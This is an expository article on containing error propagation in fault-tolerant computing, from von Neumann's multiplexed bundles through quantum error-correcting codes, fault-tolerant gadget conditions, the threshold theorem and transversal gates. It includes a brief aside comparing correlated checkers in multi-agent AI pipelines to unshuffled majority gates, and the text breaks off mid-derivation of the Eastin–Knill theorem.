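# Containing error propagation so that a single fault cannot corrupt many components

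## Why an error-correcting code is not enough

Fault tolerance is the ability of a machine to give correct results while some of its parts are failing. Machines usually achieve it through redundancy, which means storing or computing the same thing several times, comparing the copies, and repairing the ones that disagree. The parts that compare and repair can fail too, and much of the theory deals with this problem. John von Neumann first treated it mathematically in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a 1952 lecture course printed in 1956. Physicists returned to it in 1995 and 1996, when they worked out how to protect quantum computers, and it now arises in a looser form in groups of AI programs that hand work to one another.

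A fault is a failure of one component at one moment, such as a gate (an elementary operation on one or a few bits) malfunctioning or a stored bit flipping. An error is a wrong value that a fault leaves in the data. Errors can multiply without further faults, through error propagation, because a working gate given a wrong input will often produce a wrong output, which then goes on to other gates. A design contains error propagation if one fault never causes more errors than the machine can correct.

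### Three copies and a vote

The simplest error-correcting code stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and recovers the value by majority vote. The three bits that hold one value form a block. A code's distance is the smallest number of single-component errors that turns one valid encoded state into another. This code has distance 3, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111. A code of distance d can correct (d−1)/2 errors per block, rounded down, so this code can correct one.

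Suppose noise flips each bit independently with probability p. The majority vote fails if two or three of the three bits flip, which has probability 3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ (Watrous 2025, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*). For p = 1% that is about 0.03%, more than thirty times lower, and the code helps for any p below one half. But when exactly two bits flip, the correction makes things worse by flipping the remaining good bit, which leaves all three bits wrong and no sign of an error.

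This calculation takes a perfect voter for granted. Let the voter itself give the wrong answer with probability q. The result is now wrong if the voter works on a bad majority, or if it fails on a good one, and von Neumann's formula for the combined probability is

q + (1 − 2q)(3p² − 2p³).

More copies would shrink the second term but not q. With p and q both at 1%, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single unprotected bit. Von Neumann made the general point that every output comes directly from some last component, so the whole machine cannot be more reliable than that component.

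Even a faulty voter helps in a long computation, because errors accumulate without correction. By von Neumann's recursion, a one-bit memory that refreshes itself through a gate with a fault rate of 0.5% holds the right value with probability 68% after 100 cycles and 50.3% after 500. If every stage ends in a vote among three independent copies, the error rate settles at roughly q + 3q², where q is the voter's fault rate. In von Neumann's example, a voter that fails 8% of the time holds the error rate at about 10%. This works only while q is below one sixth. At or above one sixth, each round of voting adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate drifts towards 50%.

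### Decoding in order to compute

A code of this kind suits data that only have to be sent or stored. A computer also has to change its data, and the obvious way is to decode the block into a single bit, apply the gate to that bit, and encode the result again.

In one such step, the decoder reduces three bits to one by majority vote, the gate acts on that bit and fails with probability q, and the encoder makes three copies of the result. If the result is a wrong 1, it becomes 111, which is a valid block. Its three bits agree, so no later vote can correct the error. The code therefore protects the data only between steps. Each gate still contributes its full fault rate, as it would with no code, and the decoder adds about as much again. For a program of a million gates with q = 0.01%, that means about 100 wrong results from the gates and another 100 or so from the decoders.

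Watrous concludes that the gates of a quantum computer must act on encoded data, which must never leave the protection of the code, and the same holds for any machine with unreliable gates. But data still have to enter the code at the start of the computation and leave it at the end. Gottesman (2026), in *Surviving as a Quantum Computer in a Classical World*, recalls a sceptic who compared this to getting out of a car in the rain and getting wet before the umbrella is open. The reply was to park under a roof. A quantum computation can start from a standard encoded state, which the machine can prepare and check, and end with a measurement of data that are still encoded. An ordinary computer, which the theory treats as reliable, then does the decoding. This does not protect an input that arrives as an unencoded qubit in an unknown state, because a single fault at the start of the encoding can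 ruin it and nothing later in the circuit can restore it.

### Von Neumann's bundles

Von Neumann's first method for correcting errors throughout a computation was to build the network in triplicate and vote at every layer. He proved that this keeps errors under control if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time. But the number of components roughly triples with each additional layer, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many. He called the procedure impractical and moved on to a second design.

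In that design, a bundle of N wires carries each value from beginning to end. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle stands for 1; if at most 7% are on, it stands for 0; anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each computing stage consists of N gates. The first gate takes the first wire of each incoming bundle, the second gate takes the second wire, and so on. A fault in one gate therefore spoils only one wire out of N.

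But errors already present in the inputs can add up. If two bundles each have 3% of their wires wrong, the output may have about 6% wrong, and a few such stages would push the bundle into the forbidden middle zone. So a restoring stage follows every computing stage. In its simplest form, it splits each wire into three branches, shuffles all the branches, and feeds them in threes into N majority gates. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong before, about 3α² − 2α³ are wrong afterwards, so 7% wrong falls to about 1.4%. The formula is the same as for the repetition code because each gate outputs the majority value of its three inputs.

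The majority gates in the restoring stage are as unreliable as all the others. At a fault rate of 0.5%, they raise that 1.4% to about 1.9%, still far below 7%. The stage works despite its own faults because each one damages only one wire, and the stage only has to remove more errors than it adds. The earlier limit, that a machine is no better than its last component, no longer applies because no single component produces the output.

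Von Neumann carried out the full analysis for machines made only of NAND gates, which have two inputs and give 0 only when both are 1. Such a machine tolerates any fault rate below 1.07% per gate, because the risk of malfunction then falls quickly as the bundles get thicker. At or above that rate, the risk stays above a fixed minimum however thick the bundles are. With a fault rate of 0.5%, the chance that one bundled operation malfunctions is about 3% for 1,000 wires, a few in a million for 5,000, and a few in ten billion for 10,000. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He thought such bundles were not feasible with the technology of the day, though conceivable with much smaller components.

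The literature, including Unger's *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), often gives 0.73% as von Neumann's figure. That number belongs to the triplicated single wires, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists the two results separately. Neither figure is a fundamental limit. For formulas, which are circuits in which each gate feeds only one other, Unger proved that the exact limit with two-input gates is about 8.86%, and he conjectured the same for circuits in general. With three-input gates, Evans and Schulman's bound rules out reliable computation above about 21%, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) reports, though the three-input majority gate stops helping at one sixth. Later work has kept the alternation of computing and restoring even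 as the numbers have changed, and Tan and colleagues treat it as the hallmark of this line of work. The number of extra gates it requires is modest in theory: the total grows by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the circuit's size to the acceptable failure probability.

The calculation depends on shuffling the wires. The three branches of one wire always carry the same value, so if all three went into the same majority gate, that gate would pass any error straight through. The formula 3α² − 2α³ holds only if the three inputs go wrong independently. Feedback makes the danger worse. Von Neumann describes a gate whose output returns to its own input, so that it should fire at every second tick. If it misses a beat, it fires on the wrong ticks until another fault happens to correct it. Without shuffling, a bundle of such gates is a collection of separate gates, each of which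 preserves its own mistakes. He also admitted that his basic assumption, a constant fault rate that depends neither on time nor on the inputs, was unrealistic, and he did not attempt the harder case.

### Qubits, syndromes and ancillas

Quantum computers must also alternate between computing and correction, but they cannot take a vote by reading the data. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the squared magnitudes of α and β are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. Reading the qubit gives one of the two values and destroys the combination. Quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown qubit, but one can instead spread it over three qubits as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩.

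The two basic errors on a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ are a bit flip, written X, which exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a phase flip, written Z, which reverses the sign of β. The phase flip has no counterpart in an ordinary bit. Partial errors, such as a slight rotation of the phase by an angle θ, need no separate treatment. If the code can correct Z errors, measuring its checks leaves either no error, with probability cos²θ, or a complete Z error, with probability sin²θ, and the measurement shows which.

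To find an X error in the three-qubit block, the circuit checks whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third agree. It writes the two results onto two extra qubits, called ancillas, and measures only those. The string of results is called the syndrome. The syndrome 00 means no error, 10 means an error on the first qubit, 11 on the second and 01 on the third. The results are the same for |000⟩ and |111⟩, so they show where the error is without revealing anything about α or β.

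The same code leaves a qubit more vulnerable to Z errors than no code at all. A phase flip on any of the three qubits gives α|000⟩ − β|111⟩, which is a valid encoding of a different qubit state, so the syndrome remains 00. The code has distance 1 for Z errors, and because any of three qubits can now suffer one, the risk is nearly three times that of a bare qubit. Better codes handle both X and Z errors. Gottesman's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* uses one as its standard example, which spreads one qubit over seven and corrects any error on a single one of them.

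Even a good code doesn't solve the problem of the faulty voter, because the ancillas can be wrong, and so can the gates that connect them to the data. Gottesman notes that this kind of correction can never make the data more reliable than the ancillas, although using fresh ancillas in every round keeps errors from building up. The voting formula also leaves out the fact that a gate between two qubits can carry an error from one to the other even when the gate works correctly, so a poorly designed check may spread the errors it was meant to find. The threshold theorem guarantees reliable computations of any length below some constant fault rate, but it requires circuits that keep this spread within what the code can correct.

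### The same question for AI agents

An agent here is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program interpreter and acting on what they return. Its context is all the text the model sees when it produces its next output. In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task among several subagents. If a subagent writes a false statement, that is a fault. If another agent then reasons correctly from the statement and reaches a false conclusion, the error has propagated. Designers often add an agent to check the others' work, much as an engineer adds a voter to a circuit. But the checker is also a language model, and its context may contain the other agent's own account of the task, or the same mistaken document that misled that agent. Its agreement may then be little more informative than the output of a majority gate whose three inputs all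 branch from one wire.

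## What a fault-tolerant gadget must guarantee

The most common two-qubit gate is the controlled-NOT, or CNOT, which flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. Quantum circuits use CNOTs to encode data, compute, and write the results of checks onto ancillas. Even a perfect CNOT can turn one error into two, and the conditions for fault tolerance exist largely to limit this spread.

### How correct gates spread errors

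If an X error makes the control qubit 1 when it should be 0, the CNOT flips a target that it should have left alone, and both qubits are then wrong. An X error on the target does not spread to the control. Bit flips spread in the same way in an ordinary computer.

Z errors travel the other way, from the target to the control. If the target should be in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ (ignoring normalization), exchanging 0 and 1 does not change it, so the CNOT should leave both qubits unchanged. A Z error turns the target into |0⟩ − |1⟩, and exchanging 0 and 1 now reverses its sign. The CNOT makes the exchange only where the control is 1, so the control's |1⟩ picks up the minus sign, which is a Z error on the control. The target also keeps its original Z error.

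Gottesman (2009), in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, derives both cases from one rule. If a state |ψ⟩ already has an error E when a perfect gate U acts on it, then

UE|ψ⟩ = (UEU†) U|ψ⟩,

where U† is the operation that undoes U. The right-hand side is the correct output, U|ψ⟩, with a new error UEU† on it. For the CNOT, writing the control first and I for no error, this gives

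X ⊗ I → X ⊗ X and I ⊗ Z → Z ⊗ Z.

A gate on a single qubit can change the kind of error but not the number of errors. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns an X error into a Z error. According to Gottesman's newer book, any two-qubit gate that can entangle its qubits, putting them in a joint state that can't be described one qubit at a time, passes errors in both directions.

Two CNOTs inside one block are enough for a single fault to defeat a code. For example, the circuit that encodes α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ in the three-qubit code adds a second and third qubit in the state |0⟩. It then applies a CNOT from the first qubit to the second and another from the first to the third, which gives α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. If an X error hits the first qubit after both gates, the block has one error and the majority vote removes it. If the error comes between the two gates, the second CNOT copies it to the third qubit,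 which gives α|101⟩ + β|010⟩. The vote then flips the one good qubit, and the block ends up as α|111⟩ + β|000⟩, a valid encoding of the wrong state. If the error comes before both gates, all three qubits are wrong and the checks detect nothing.

An error of this kind in the encoded data is a logical error. Correction either missed it or, as with the two wrong qubits, produced it by adding to the existing errors.

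### The conditions

A gadget is a small circuit that performs one operation, or one round of correction, on encoded data. A location is any point in a circuit where a fault can occur, whether a qubit preparation, a gate, a measurement, or a step in which a qubit is idle. A two-qubit gate is one location, although a fault there may damage both qubits in any way. Calculations on measurement results aren't locations, since they run on a reliable classical computer. To make a circuit fault-tolerant, a designer replaces each location with a gadget and puts a correction gadget between consecutive gadgets.

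A fault-tolerant gadget must do more than work correctly when nothing fails. Gottesman states the further requirements using the ideal decoder, an imaginary device that corrects a block without any faults and returns the single qubit the block encodes. Comparing what the decoder would return before and after a gadget shows what the gadget has done to the encoded data, however many physical errors the block carries.

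In the conditions below, the code can correct t errors per block, the blocks that enter the gadget have r errors in total, and s faults occur inside the gadget.

| Gadget | Condition | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | s ≤ t | The block is at most s errors away from a valid encoded state, and it decodes to the intended one. |
| Gate | r + s ≤ t | Each outgoing block has at most r + s errors, and the outgoing blocks decode to what a perfect gate would produce from the decoded inputs. |
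| Measurement | r + s ≤ t | The result is the same as if the ideal decoder had acted first and a perfect measurement had followed. |
| Correction, any input | s ≤ t | The block is at most s errors away from some valid encoded state. |
| Correction, limited input | r + s ≤ t | The encoded data are the same as before. |

For a code with t = 1, a gate gadget must tolerate one error in its input or one fault in the gadget itself, but not both. The conditions require nothing when input errors and faults total more than t, because the code could not repair the block.

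The condition on correction gadgets with any input applies even to a block that is damaged beyond repair. The gadget can't restore the lost data in that case, and the valid state it produces may well be the wrong one. But it does clear away the old physical errors, so the number that remain depends only on the faults in the latest round of correction. Without this, many faults early in a computation could leave a block so far from any valid state that the guarantees for later gadgets would no longer hold. Spencer, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, call correction with this property strong. They also describe weak correction, which has to work only on inputs that can arise in a fault-tolerant computation. Weak correction is often enough in practice and can require fewer resources, but it makes proofs about long chains of gadgets harder.

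### Between blocks and within a block

The gate condition allows errors to pass from one block to another because an encoded CNOT must connect two blocks, and X errors will spread through it from the control block to the target block. A well-designed gadget ensures that an error on one qubit of the control block reaches only one qubit of the target block. Each block then has only one error, which its own checks and round of correction can repair. If both errors were in the same block, a code with t = 1 would fail. The usual way to meet the condition is a transversal gate, which never lets two qubits of the same block interact.

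The r in this condition is a sum over all incoming blocks. If the control block has an X error on its third qubit and the target block has one on its fifth, a perfect encoded CNOT copies the control block's error to the target block, which then has two. A code with t = 1 could have corrected the single error in each incoming block, but it can't correct both errors now in the target block. Spencer and colleagues apply the limit r to each incoming block separately and still require at most r + s errors in each outgoing block. Taken literally, their condition would disqualify the standard encoded CNOT, so Gottesman's version is the one to use.

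Correction should therefore come before errors from different blocks can combine. This is one reason to put a correction gadget after every operation, including the waiting steps, in which stored qubits decay.

### Why two faults are so much better than one

Take a code with t = 1 and gadgets that meet all the conditions. No single fault can then cause a logical error. It takes at least two, close enough together in the circuit to combine before correction removes the first. If faults are independent and each location fails with probability p, a particular pair of locations fails with probability p². Let A be the number of harmful pairs, meaning those that can cause a logical error in one encoded operation. Adding up their probabilities gives

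p₁ ≤ A·p²

for the logical error rate p₁ of that operation. Strictly, a count restricted to harmful pairs also needs a small extra term for groups of three or more faults that do harm although no two of them would. Counting every pair, harmful or not, avoids the extra term at the price of a larger A.

Suppose A is 10,000, roughly the number of pairs among 142 locations, and p is 10⁻⁵. The logical error rate is then at most 10⁴ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the physical fault rate. That is a modest gain for so much extra hardware, but a designer can encode the circuit again, because the encoded circuit is also made of preparations, gates, measurements and waits. Each physical gate in the gadgets is replaced by a gadget, which lowers its fault rate from 10⁻⁵ to at most 10⁻⁶. The logical error rate is then at most 10⁴ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁸ after the second level and 10⁴ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹² after the third.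 A program with a million operations would have about ten expected faults without encoding, but with three levels its chance of any logical error is at most one in a million.

The improvement speeds up because each level squares the ratio between the error rate and 1/A. That ratio starts at one tenth and falls to 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. After k levels,

pₖ ≤ (1/A) · (A·p)^(2^k).

If p is above 1/A, which is 10⁻⁴ in this example, the bound rises with each level. A physical fault rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ after one level and 1.6 × 10⁻³ after two. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the machine gets worse, but they no longer guarantee that it gets better.

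All of this depends on the absence of single faults that do the damage alone. Let the same circuit contain ten locations at which one fault leaves two errors in a block and so causes a logical error. The rate is now about

10p + A·p² = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶,

roughly ten times worse than with no encoding. The 10,000 harmful pairs contribute only one percent of it. Nesting makes matters worse, because every gadget at the next level contains the same ten weak points. The second level gives about 10⁻³ and the third about 2%. Better components can't rescue the design either, since 10p is larger than p however small p is. So a circuit like this has no threshold, even though its code is sound and more than nine tenths of its locations are harmless on their own. The ten locations need a different design, not better hardware.

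### Extended rectangles

The count of harmful fault pairs must cover more than the gate gadget alone. Suppose one fault in the correction step before a gate leaves one error in a block, as the conditions allow, and one fault in the gate gadget then adds another. The block now has two errors, even though each gadget had only one fault.

Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, therefore count faults over a larger unit, the extended rectangle, which consists of a gate gadget and the correction steps just before and after it on every block involved. An encoded CNOT acts on two blocks, so its extended rectangle contains five gadgets, with two corrections before the gate and two after. An extended rectangle is good if it contains at most t faults and bad otherwise.

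A good extended rectangle performs its operation correctly, and the proof applies the conditions in turn. Suppose the corrections before the gate have s₁ faults, the gate gadget has s₂, and the corrections after it have s₃, with s₁ + s₂ + s₃ at most t.

1. Whatever state the blocks arrive in, the first corrections bring them to within s₁ errors of valid encoded states.
2. The gate gadget starts with at most s₁ errors and adds s₂ faults. It therefore performs the right operation on the encoded data and leaves at most s₁ + s₂ errors in each block.
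3. Each correction after the gate receives at most s₁ + s₂ errors and has at most s₃ faults. The total is still no more than t, so the encoded data survive unchanged.

If every extended rectangle in the circuit is good, the final results have exactly the same probabilities as those of a perfect machine.

Earlier proofs could use a smaller unit because they used codes of distance 5 or more. Such a code corrects two errors, so one can design a gadget that takes in one error per block, suffers one fault, and still leaves only one error per block. With distance 3, an incoming error plus a fault may be more than the code can correct, so whether a gadget works depends on the gadgets just before it. Designers still prefer distance-3 codes because their smaller blocks need fewer gates, which leaves fewer places for faults. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek stated the right criterion for these codes without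 proving it, and Aliferis and colleagues later proved it. Reichardt independently proved a threshold for the seven-qubit code by a different method in *Fault-tolerance threshold for a distance-three quantum code*.

### The problem of overlap

Consecutive extended rectangles overlap because they share the correction step between their gates. With t = 1, two faults in that shared step make both rectangles bad. The chance of both being bad is therefore of order p², rather than the p⁴ it would be if the rectangles failed independently. This is a problem for nested encoding, because each bad rectangle counts as one fault at the next level, and the argument there depends on two such faults together being much rarer than one.

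Cutting the circuit into rectangles that don't overlap would not work, because faults at the end of one rectangle could combine with faults at the start of the next, even if neither rectangle contained more faults than it could tolerate.

The remedy is to count faults in the shared correction step against only one of the two rectangles. In Gottesman's version, the analysis starts at the end of the circuit and works backwards. Whenever it finds a bad rectangle, it removes the shared correction step from the rectangle before it and counts the faults in what is left. Suppose there is one fault in the shared step, one in the earlier gate and one in the later gate. Both rectangles contain two faults, so both look bad. The later rectangle keeps the shared step and counts as bad, which leaves the earlier one with a single fault, so it counts as good. This matches what happened in the circuit, because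 the earlier gate performed the right operation on the encoded data and the logical error arose afterwards. The three faults therefore amount to one logical fault, at the later gate. Two neighbouring rectangles both count as bad only if each has its own separate set of more than t faults, and then the probabilities multiply as they should.

Logical errors at different places can also be related, even if the physical faults were independent, because what goes wrong in a bad rectangle can depend on physical errors left over from earlier ones. Gottesman deals with this by assuming less about the noise from the start, only that for any chosen set of m locations, the probability that all of them fail is at most pᵐ. This is called local stochastic noise. It puts no limit on what the faulty locations do, and an opponent could even coordinate their effects to cause the most trouble. If the physical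 circuit satisfies this assumption, the circuit it simulates satisfies it too, with p replaced by A·p^(t+1), so the same step can be repeated at every level.

### The threshold theorem

By the theorem, there is a fault rate p_T greater than zero with the following property. If the noise is local stochastic with p below p_T, then for any ideal circuit C and any tolerance ε, some fault-tolerant circuit has output probabilities that differ from those of C by at most ε in total. The numbers of qubits and time steps each grow by at most a fixed power of the logarithm of |C|/ε, where |C| is the number of locations in C.

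For a code that corrects t errors, the proof gives a threshold of at least 1/A^(1/t), where A counts the sets of t + 1 locations in the largest extended rectangle. The circuit grows only mildly because nesting reduces errors so quickly. Each level multiplies the circuit's size by a constant but raises the ratio of error rate to threshold to the power t + 1. In the example above, a fourth level would bring the error rate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰. Even so, the constants can be large. If each gadget with its correction takes about a hundred locations, three levels turn one operation into about a million.

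Using a single larger code instead of nesting requires larger gadgets, and Aliferis and colleagues point out that for many families of codes, the tolerable fault rate shrinks as the distance grows. The surface code, which arranges its qubits on a grid and checks small groups of neighbours, is one of the exceptions.

The value of the threshold depends on the code, the gadgets, the noise and the method of proof. In the mid-2000s, Aliferis and colleagues used a computer to identify the harmful pairs in circuits for a distance-3 code and proved a threshold of at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an A of about 37,000. This guarantee applies to one design, and quantum computers may still work at higher error rates. Spencer and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1% to 1% for the surface code and put the error rates of current devices between 0.01% and 0.1%. Large computations may need logical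 error rates of 10⁻⁹ or less, which takes more than physical error rates somewhat below the threshold. Spencer and colleagues estimate that the surface code can need 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits for each encoded one.

The theorem also has conditions that no improvement in the code can remove:

- The machine must work on many qubits at the same time. Waiting qubits decay, and a large machine that corrected its blocks one by one would leave most of them unattended for too long.
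- It must be able to prepare fresh qubits during the computation. Ancillas from the start of the run would have collected too many errors by the time a correction step needed them.
- Faults must not remove qubits for good. Some operation has to be able to bring a damaged qubit back to a usable state, even if the state is wrong.
- Faults that hit many locations together must be rare enough, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of locations.

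Some of the other simplifications matter less. For instance, Gottesman's gadgets assume that any two qubits can interact, but versions with gates only between neighbours also have a threshold.

### A distance for the whole circuit

A code's strength is measured by one number, its distance, but the conditions above must be checked for each gadget. *Theory of spacetime quantum fault tolerance* (Xu, Wang and Liu, 2026) defines a corresponding number for a circuit. It treats every stretch of wire between two operations as a place where a fault can occur, so the whole circuit, across space and time, becomes one large code. Two fault patterns are equivalent if correct gates turn one into the other. For example, an X fault on the control before a CNOT is equivalent to X faults on both qubits after it. The circuit's number, called the spacetime fault distance, is the smallest number of faults that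 changes the encoded result without changing the outcome of any check, including a perfect check of the output.

This number can be smaller than the distance of the code. At each of the ten bad locations in the earlier example, a single fault leaves two errors in a block of distance 3. The correction step then changes a third qubit, which completes the logical error. If a second fault had already made that same change to the third qubit, the block would be in a valid but wrong state, and no check would detect it. The circuit therefore has a fault distance of at most 2, although its code has distance 3.

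Xu and colleagues prove that the two ways of describing fault tolerance agree in an important class of cases. Let the input code have distance 2t + 1, and call a circuit correct if it preserves the intended result whenever the input errors and the faults together number at most t. Every correct circuit has a spacetime fault distance of exactly 2t + 1. If the distance were less, some pattern of 2t or fewer faults would change the result without detection. One could split this pattern into two parts with at most t faults each. Since the whole pattern triggers no check, both parts must give the same syndrome, and the decoder will apply the same correction to both. A correct circuit recovers from each part, so the two parts can differ only by something harmless. But their difference is the whole pattern, which contradicts the assumption that it changes the result. The distance can't be more than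 2t + 1 because that many input errors can turn one valid encoded state into another.

For circuits without feedback, in which no operation depends on an earlier measurement, the converse also holds. A fault distance of 2t + 1 guarantees correctness, provided the circuit performs the right operation when nothing fails. For circuits that measure syndromes, Xu and colleagues also require that faults during the measurement rounds leave a recoverable result, and that r errors and s faults never grow into more than r + s errors at the output. This last requirement is close to Gottesman's rule for gates. All three theorems cover only Clifford circuits, which use CNOTs, Hadamard gates, a quarter-turn of the phase and measurements of X or Z. Error correction mostly uses these operations, but some quantum computations need others.

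The rule against multiplication can be relaxed if the growth of errors is bounded. Suppose that up to t errors and faults can at most double in number. If the other requirements hold, the circuit still recovers from up to t/2 faults, so a code that corrects four errors would protect against any two faults instead of four. Some spreading inside a block is therefore tolerable if the designer knows its limit and uses a stronger code. But the fault distance gives only the smallest number of faults that can do harm. How often they do so also depends on A, the number of such combinations in the circuit, and two circuits with the same distance can have very different thresholds.

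## Transversal gates, their limit and the gates they cannot supply

A transversal gate does not multiply errors within a block, because no two qubits of the same block interact during the gate, directly or through a common partner. This avoids the laborious task of checking the gate gadget fault by fault.

A transversal gate on a single block is a layer of separate one-qubit gates. For several blocks, Eastin and Knill (2008), in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets*, sort the physical qubits into groups that each contain one qubit from every block, and call a gate transversal if it connects qubits only within a group. Von Neumann's computing stages already had this form.

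### The seven-qubit code

The Steane code stores one qubit in seven and corrects any single error. Three of its checks detect X errors, each by testing whether an even number of its four qubits are 1. With the qubits numbered from 1 to 7, the first check covers qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7; the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; and the third covers 1, 3, 5 and 7. An X error changes the result of every check that covers its qubit, so the syndrome is the qubit's number in binary. An error on qubit 3, for example, gives 011. Three more checks on the same sets of qubits detect Z errors in the same way.

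An encoded CNOT between two such blocks consists of seven physical CNOTs, each from a qubit of the first block to the qubit with the same number in the second. Suppose qubit 3 of the first block has an X error when the gate begins. The third CNOT copies the error to qubit 3 of the second block, and no other CNOT touches either qubit. Both blocks then have the syndrome 011, and error correction repairs qubit 3 in each. If the third CNOT fails, it can damage qubit 3 in both blocks, but that is only one error per block.

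The seven CNOTs perform an encoded CNOT because of the strings that make up the code's states. The encoded |0⟩ is an equal combination of eight strings: 0000000 and seven strings with four 1s each, such as 0001111 and 1010101. Flipping every bit in these gives the eight strings of the encoded |1⟩, which have seven or three 1s. The CNOTs add the first block's string to the second block's, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding a string from the encoded |0⟩ reshuffles the strings within the second block's set. Adding one from the encoded |1⟩ turns the strings of each set into those of the other, which is an encoded bit flip.

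Counting 1s also explains how the phase gate S, which multiplies |1⟩ by i, acts on the code. Applying S to all seven qubits multiplies a string with w ones by iʷ. The strings in the encoded |0⟩ have w = 0 or 4, so they are multiplied by 1. Those in the encoded |1⟩ have w = 3 or 7, so they are multiplied by −i instead of i. Applying the inverse gate S† to every qubit therefore gives an encoded S. Watrous notes that the Steane code can perform all of the following gates transversally.

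| Encoded gate | What the circuit does to the physical qubits |
|---|---|
| X or Z | the same gate on each of the seven |
| Hadamard | a Hadamard on each, which exchanges the X checks and the Z checks |
| S | S† on each |
| CNOT between blocks | seven CNOTs between qubits with the same number |

Combinations of these gates make up the Clifford group. They turn X and Z errors into other X and Z errors, which makes them easy to analyse. The same property makes them too weak on their own, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit built only from them. Adding one more gate is enough for universality, the ability to approximate every quantum operation as closely as desired. The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), half the phase shift of S.

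A layer of T gates does not work on the Steane code. A string with four 1s picks up a factor of e^(iπ) = −1, so seven of the strings in the encoded |0⟩ change sign while 0000000 does not, and the result is no longer a valid encoded state. A layer of T gates does work on a 15-qubit relative, the quantum Reed–Muller code, although that code has no transversal Hadamard. The strings in its encoded |0⟩ have either zero or eight 1s, which both give a factor of 1, and the strings in its encoded |1⟩ have either seven or fifteen, which both give e^(−iπ/4).

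### Relabelling and folding

Some codes allow more gates if the machine can also exchange the positions of qubits within a block. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines can do this by moving the qubits or relabeling them in software, so no physical gate has to couple them.

Relabelling qubits is safe by itself but can be dangerous in sequence with other gates. Suppose qubit 1 of block A has an X error, and a transversal CNOT copies it to qubit 1 of block B. A relabelling then turns B's qubit 1 into its qubit 2. A second CNOT would copy A's error to the new qubit 1, leaving B with two errors. Eastin and Knill describe this problem in the Bacon–Shor codes, whose encoded Hadamard includes a relabelling. The remedy is to check for errors before blocks interact under a new grouping.

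Fold-transversal gates go further and allow some interactions within a block. Breuckmann and Burton (2022), in *Fold-Transversal Clifford Gates for Quantum Codes*, start from a symmetry that exchanges a code's X checks with its Z checks. In a surface code, this symmetry is a reflection across the diagonal of the grid, as if one folded a sheet of paper. Each qubit off the fold then lies on top of a partner, and two-qubit gates may act on such pairs but on no others. There are two main types:

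- The Hadamard type applies a Hadamard to every qubit and swaps the partners.
- The phase type applies S or S† to the qubits on the fold and a controlled-Z to each pair. A controlled-Z reverses the sign if both qubits are 1.

Gates that couple pairs of qubits within a block give up the guarantee that one fault leaves at most one error in the block. A faulty controlled-Z can put an X error on both qubits in a pair, and a distance-3 code can't correct two X errors. Breuckmann and Burton call their gates trivially fault-tolerant, but Tansuwannont, Chan and Takagi (2026), in *Construction of the full logical Clifford group for high-rate quantum Reed-Muller codes*, say that such gates are not guaranteed to be fault-tolerant in general. *Transversal Clifford gates on folded surface codes* (2016) had already noted that any analysis must allow for errors that spread within pairs.

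The loss is often smaller than it sounds. If a controlled-Z works correctly but one of its qubits has an X error, the partner receives a Z error. The block then has one X error and one Z error, which the two sets of checks can find separately. Xu and colleagues prove that a phase-type gate leaves the fault distance unchanged under a simplified noise model with errors on stored qubits and wrong measurement results. That model leaves out the double fault of the controlled-Z, so the proof doesn't establish the same result for real gates. Tansuwannont and colleagues cite simulations in which particular constructions come close to fault-tolerant performance.

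A code with a larger distance can tolerate the occasional pair of errors. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues tested a 20-qubit code of distance 6 that holds two encoded qubits. On Quantinuum's Helios processor, they implemented most of the encoded gates, including a CNOT between the two encoded qubits, through relabelling and one-qubit gates. A fold-transversal phase gate completed the Clifford group, and they ran a round of error correction after each use of it. Random two-qubit Clifford operations failed with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ on the encoded qubits, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻³ on bare qubits, and they discarded no runs.

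### The Eastin–Knill theorem

The Steane code lacks a transversal T gate, and the Reed–Muller code lacks a transversal Hadamard. Eastin and Knill proved that no quantum code that can detect an arbitrary error on any one component has a universal set of transversal gates.

The proof begins with very small operations. Quantum gates form a continuum, because a phase can turn by any angle, however slight. Suppose a code had a continuous family of transversal gates U(ε), starting from the gate that does nothing at ε = 0. Each gate in the family is a product of one-qubit gates, so its exponent is a sum of one-qubit terms:

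U(ε) = e^(iεD), with D = α₁H₁ + α₂H₂ + … + αₙHₙ,

where Hⱼ acts only on qubit j and the α's are numbers. For small ε, U(ε) is close to 1 + iεD.

Let P be the projection onto the valid encoded states. An encoded gate must turn valid states into valid states, so D must do so too, which gives DP = PDP. The code also detects every error on a single qubit. In mathematical terms, PHⱼP = cⱼP, where the number cⱼ is the same for all encoded states. If it weren't, Hⱼ could change the data without any check noticing. Together these facts give

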